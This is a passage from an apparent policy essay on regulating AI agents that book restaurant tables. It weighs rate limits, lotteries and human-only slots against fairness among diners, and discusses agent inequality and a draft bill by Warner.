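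A limit on how often each person can check for a table does well on the proportionality test because it slows the fastest agents but still lets them save their users the trouble of looking. The second part of the test, which requires the least restrictive rule, is harder to meet because a lottery would remove the advantage of speed without limiting agents at all. The limit is therefore the least restrictive rule only when there is no time for a draw, such as when someone cancels a table an hour before dinner.

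Warner's draft makes such a limit harder to defend, because any limit on requests has to reflect how costly, complicated or risky it is for the platform to give agents access. Unfairness to other diners isn't a cost to the platform. The platform could argue that angry customers are a risk to its business, but an agent provider could ask the FTC to review the limit. The draft also lets a platform charge for requests above a threshold. If the platform charged for extra requests instead of refusing them, people who could afford more would find cancellations sooner, and a rule meant to cover server costs would let the platform sell them that advantage. Congress could fix both problems by adding fair allocation among users as a ground for limits and forbidding platforms to sell exemptions from them.

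A restaurant could go further and release some tables only to people who book by hand. Suppose 20 of 100 people have fast agents, and the restaurant opens five tables to everyone at nine and another five at ten for booking by hand only. The agents take the first five, which gives each of their users a 25% chance. The 15 who miss out then compete by hand with the other 80, and each of those 95 people has about a 5% chance. Overall, an agent user has a 29% chance and everyone else has about 5%. If agents could book all ten tables, their users would each have a 50% chance and everyone else would have none. Reserving all ten for booking by hand would give everyone a 10% chance, provided they are equally quick.

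This rule is harder to justify than a speed limit. It again excludes the nurse and people who use an agent because they can't easily operate a web page, so it would need an exception for them. It also relies on detecting agents, and a filter as poor as the one Wang and colleagues tested would mostly turn away honest agents and let disguised ones book the tables. Pattison and colleagues would allow human-only spaces in exceptional cases, with a specific justification. A platform would struggle to provide one if it could instead run a draw or limit everyone to the same pace.

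### Unequal agents

Even a universal right to use an agent would leave some people with much better agents than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp et al., 2025) divides the problem into availability, quality and quantity. It also distinguishes formal access to an agent from the ability to use it effectively, and access to an AI model from having a working agent. A diner with a free chatbot and a legal right to send an agent to OpenTable might still have no software that can complete the booking.

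Quality also depends on whom the agent works for. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) warn that platform-controlled agents could increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They want "agent advocates" that act for users and could help them switch platforms and coordinate with each other. An advocate could tell a diner that the restaurant has a free table on a competing site, which OpenTable has little reason to let its own assistant do. The duties of loyalty in Warner's bill are meant to produce agents like this. But a perfectly loyal agent will also try its hardest to get its user the last table, so loyalty doesn't help the other diners who want it.

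Pattison and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that weaker agents lose when they negotiate with stronger ones. They mention two remedies from other researchers: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that match agents of similar ability. Matching could work in a negotiation over the price of a used car, but not when a thousand agents of every kind want the same table at nine o'clock. A free basic agent would help more, provided that paid agents were no faster.

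Of the inequalities between users, the difference in how many searches their agents can make is the easiest to prevent, and Warner's draft handles it worst. The draft lets each user appoint any number of agents and applies its request thresholds to each agent rather than each person. Someone could therefore get round the thresholds by running more agents, as with the limits in permission files. The platform could close this gap by counting all the searches made for one person together. It would need to know which agents were working for the same person, but not which company built them.
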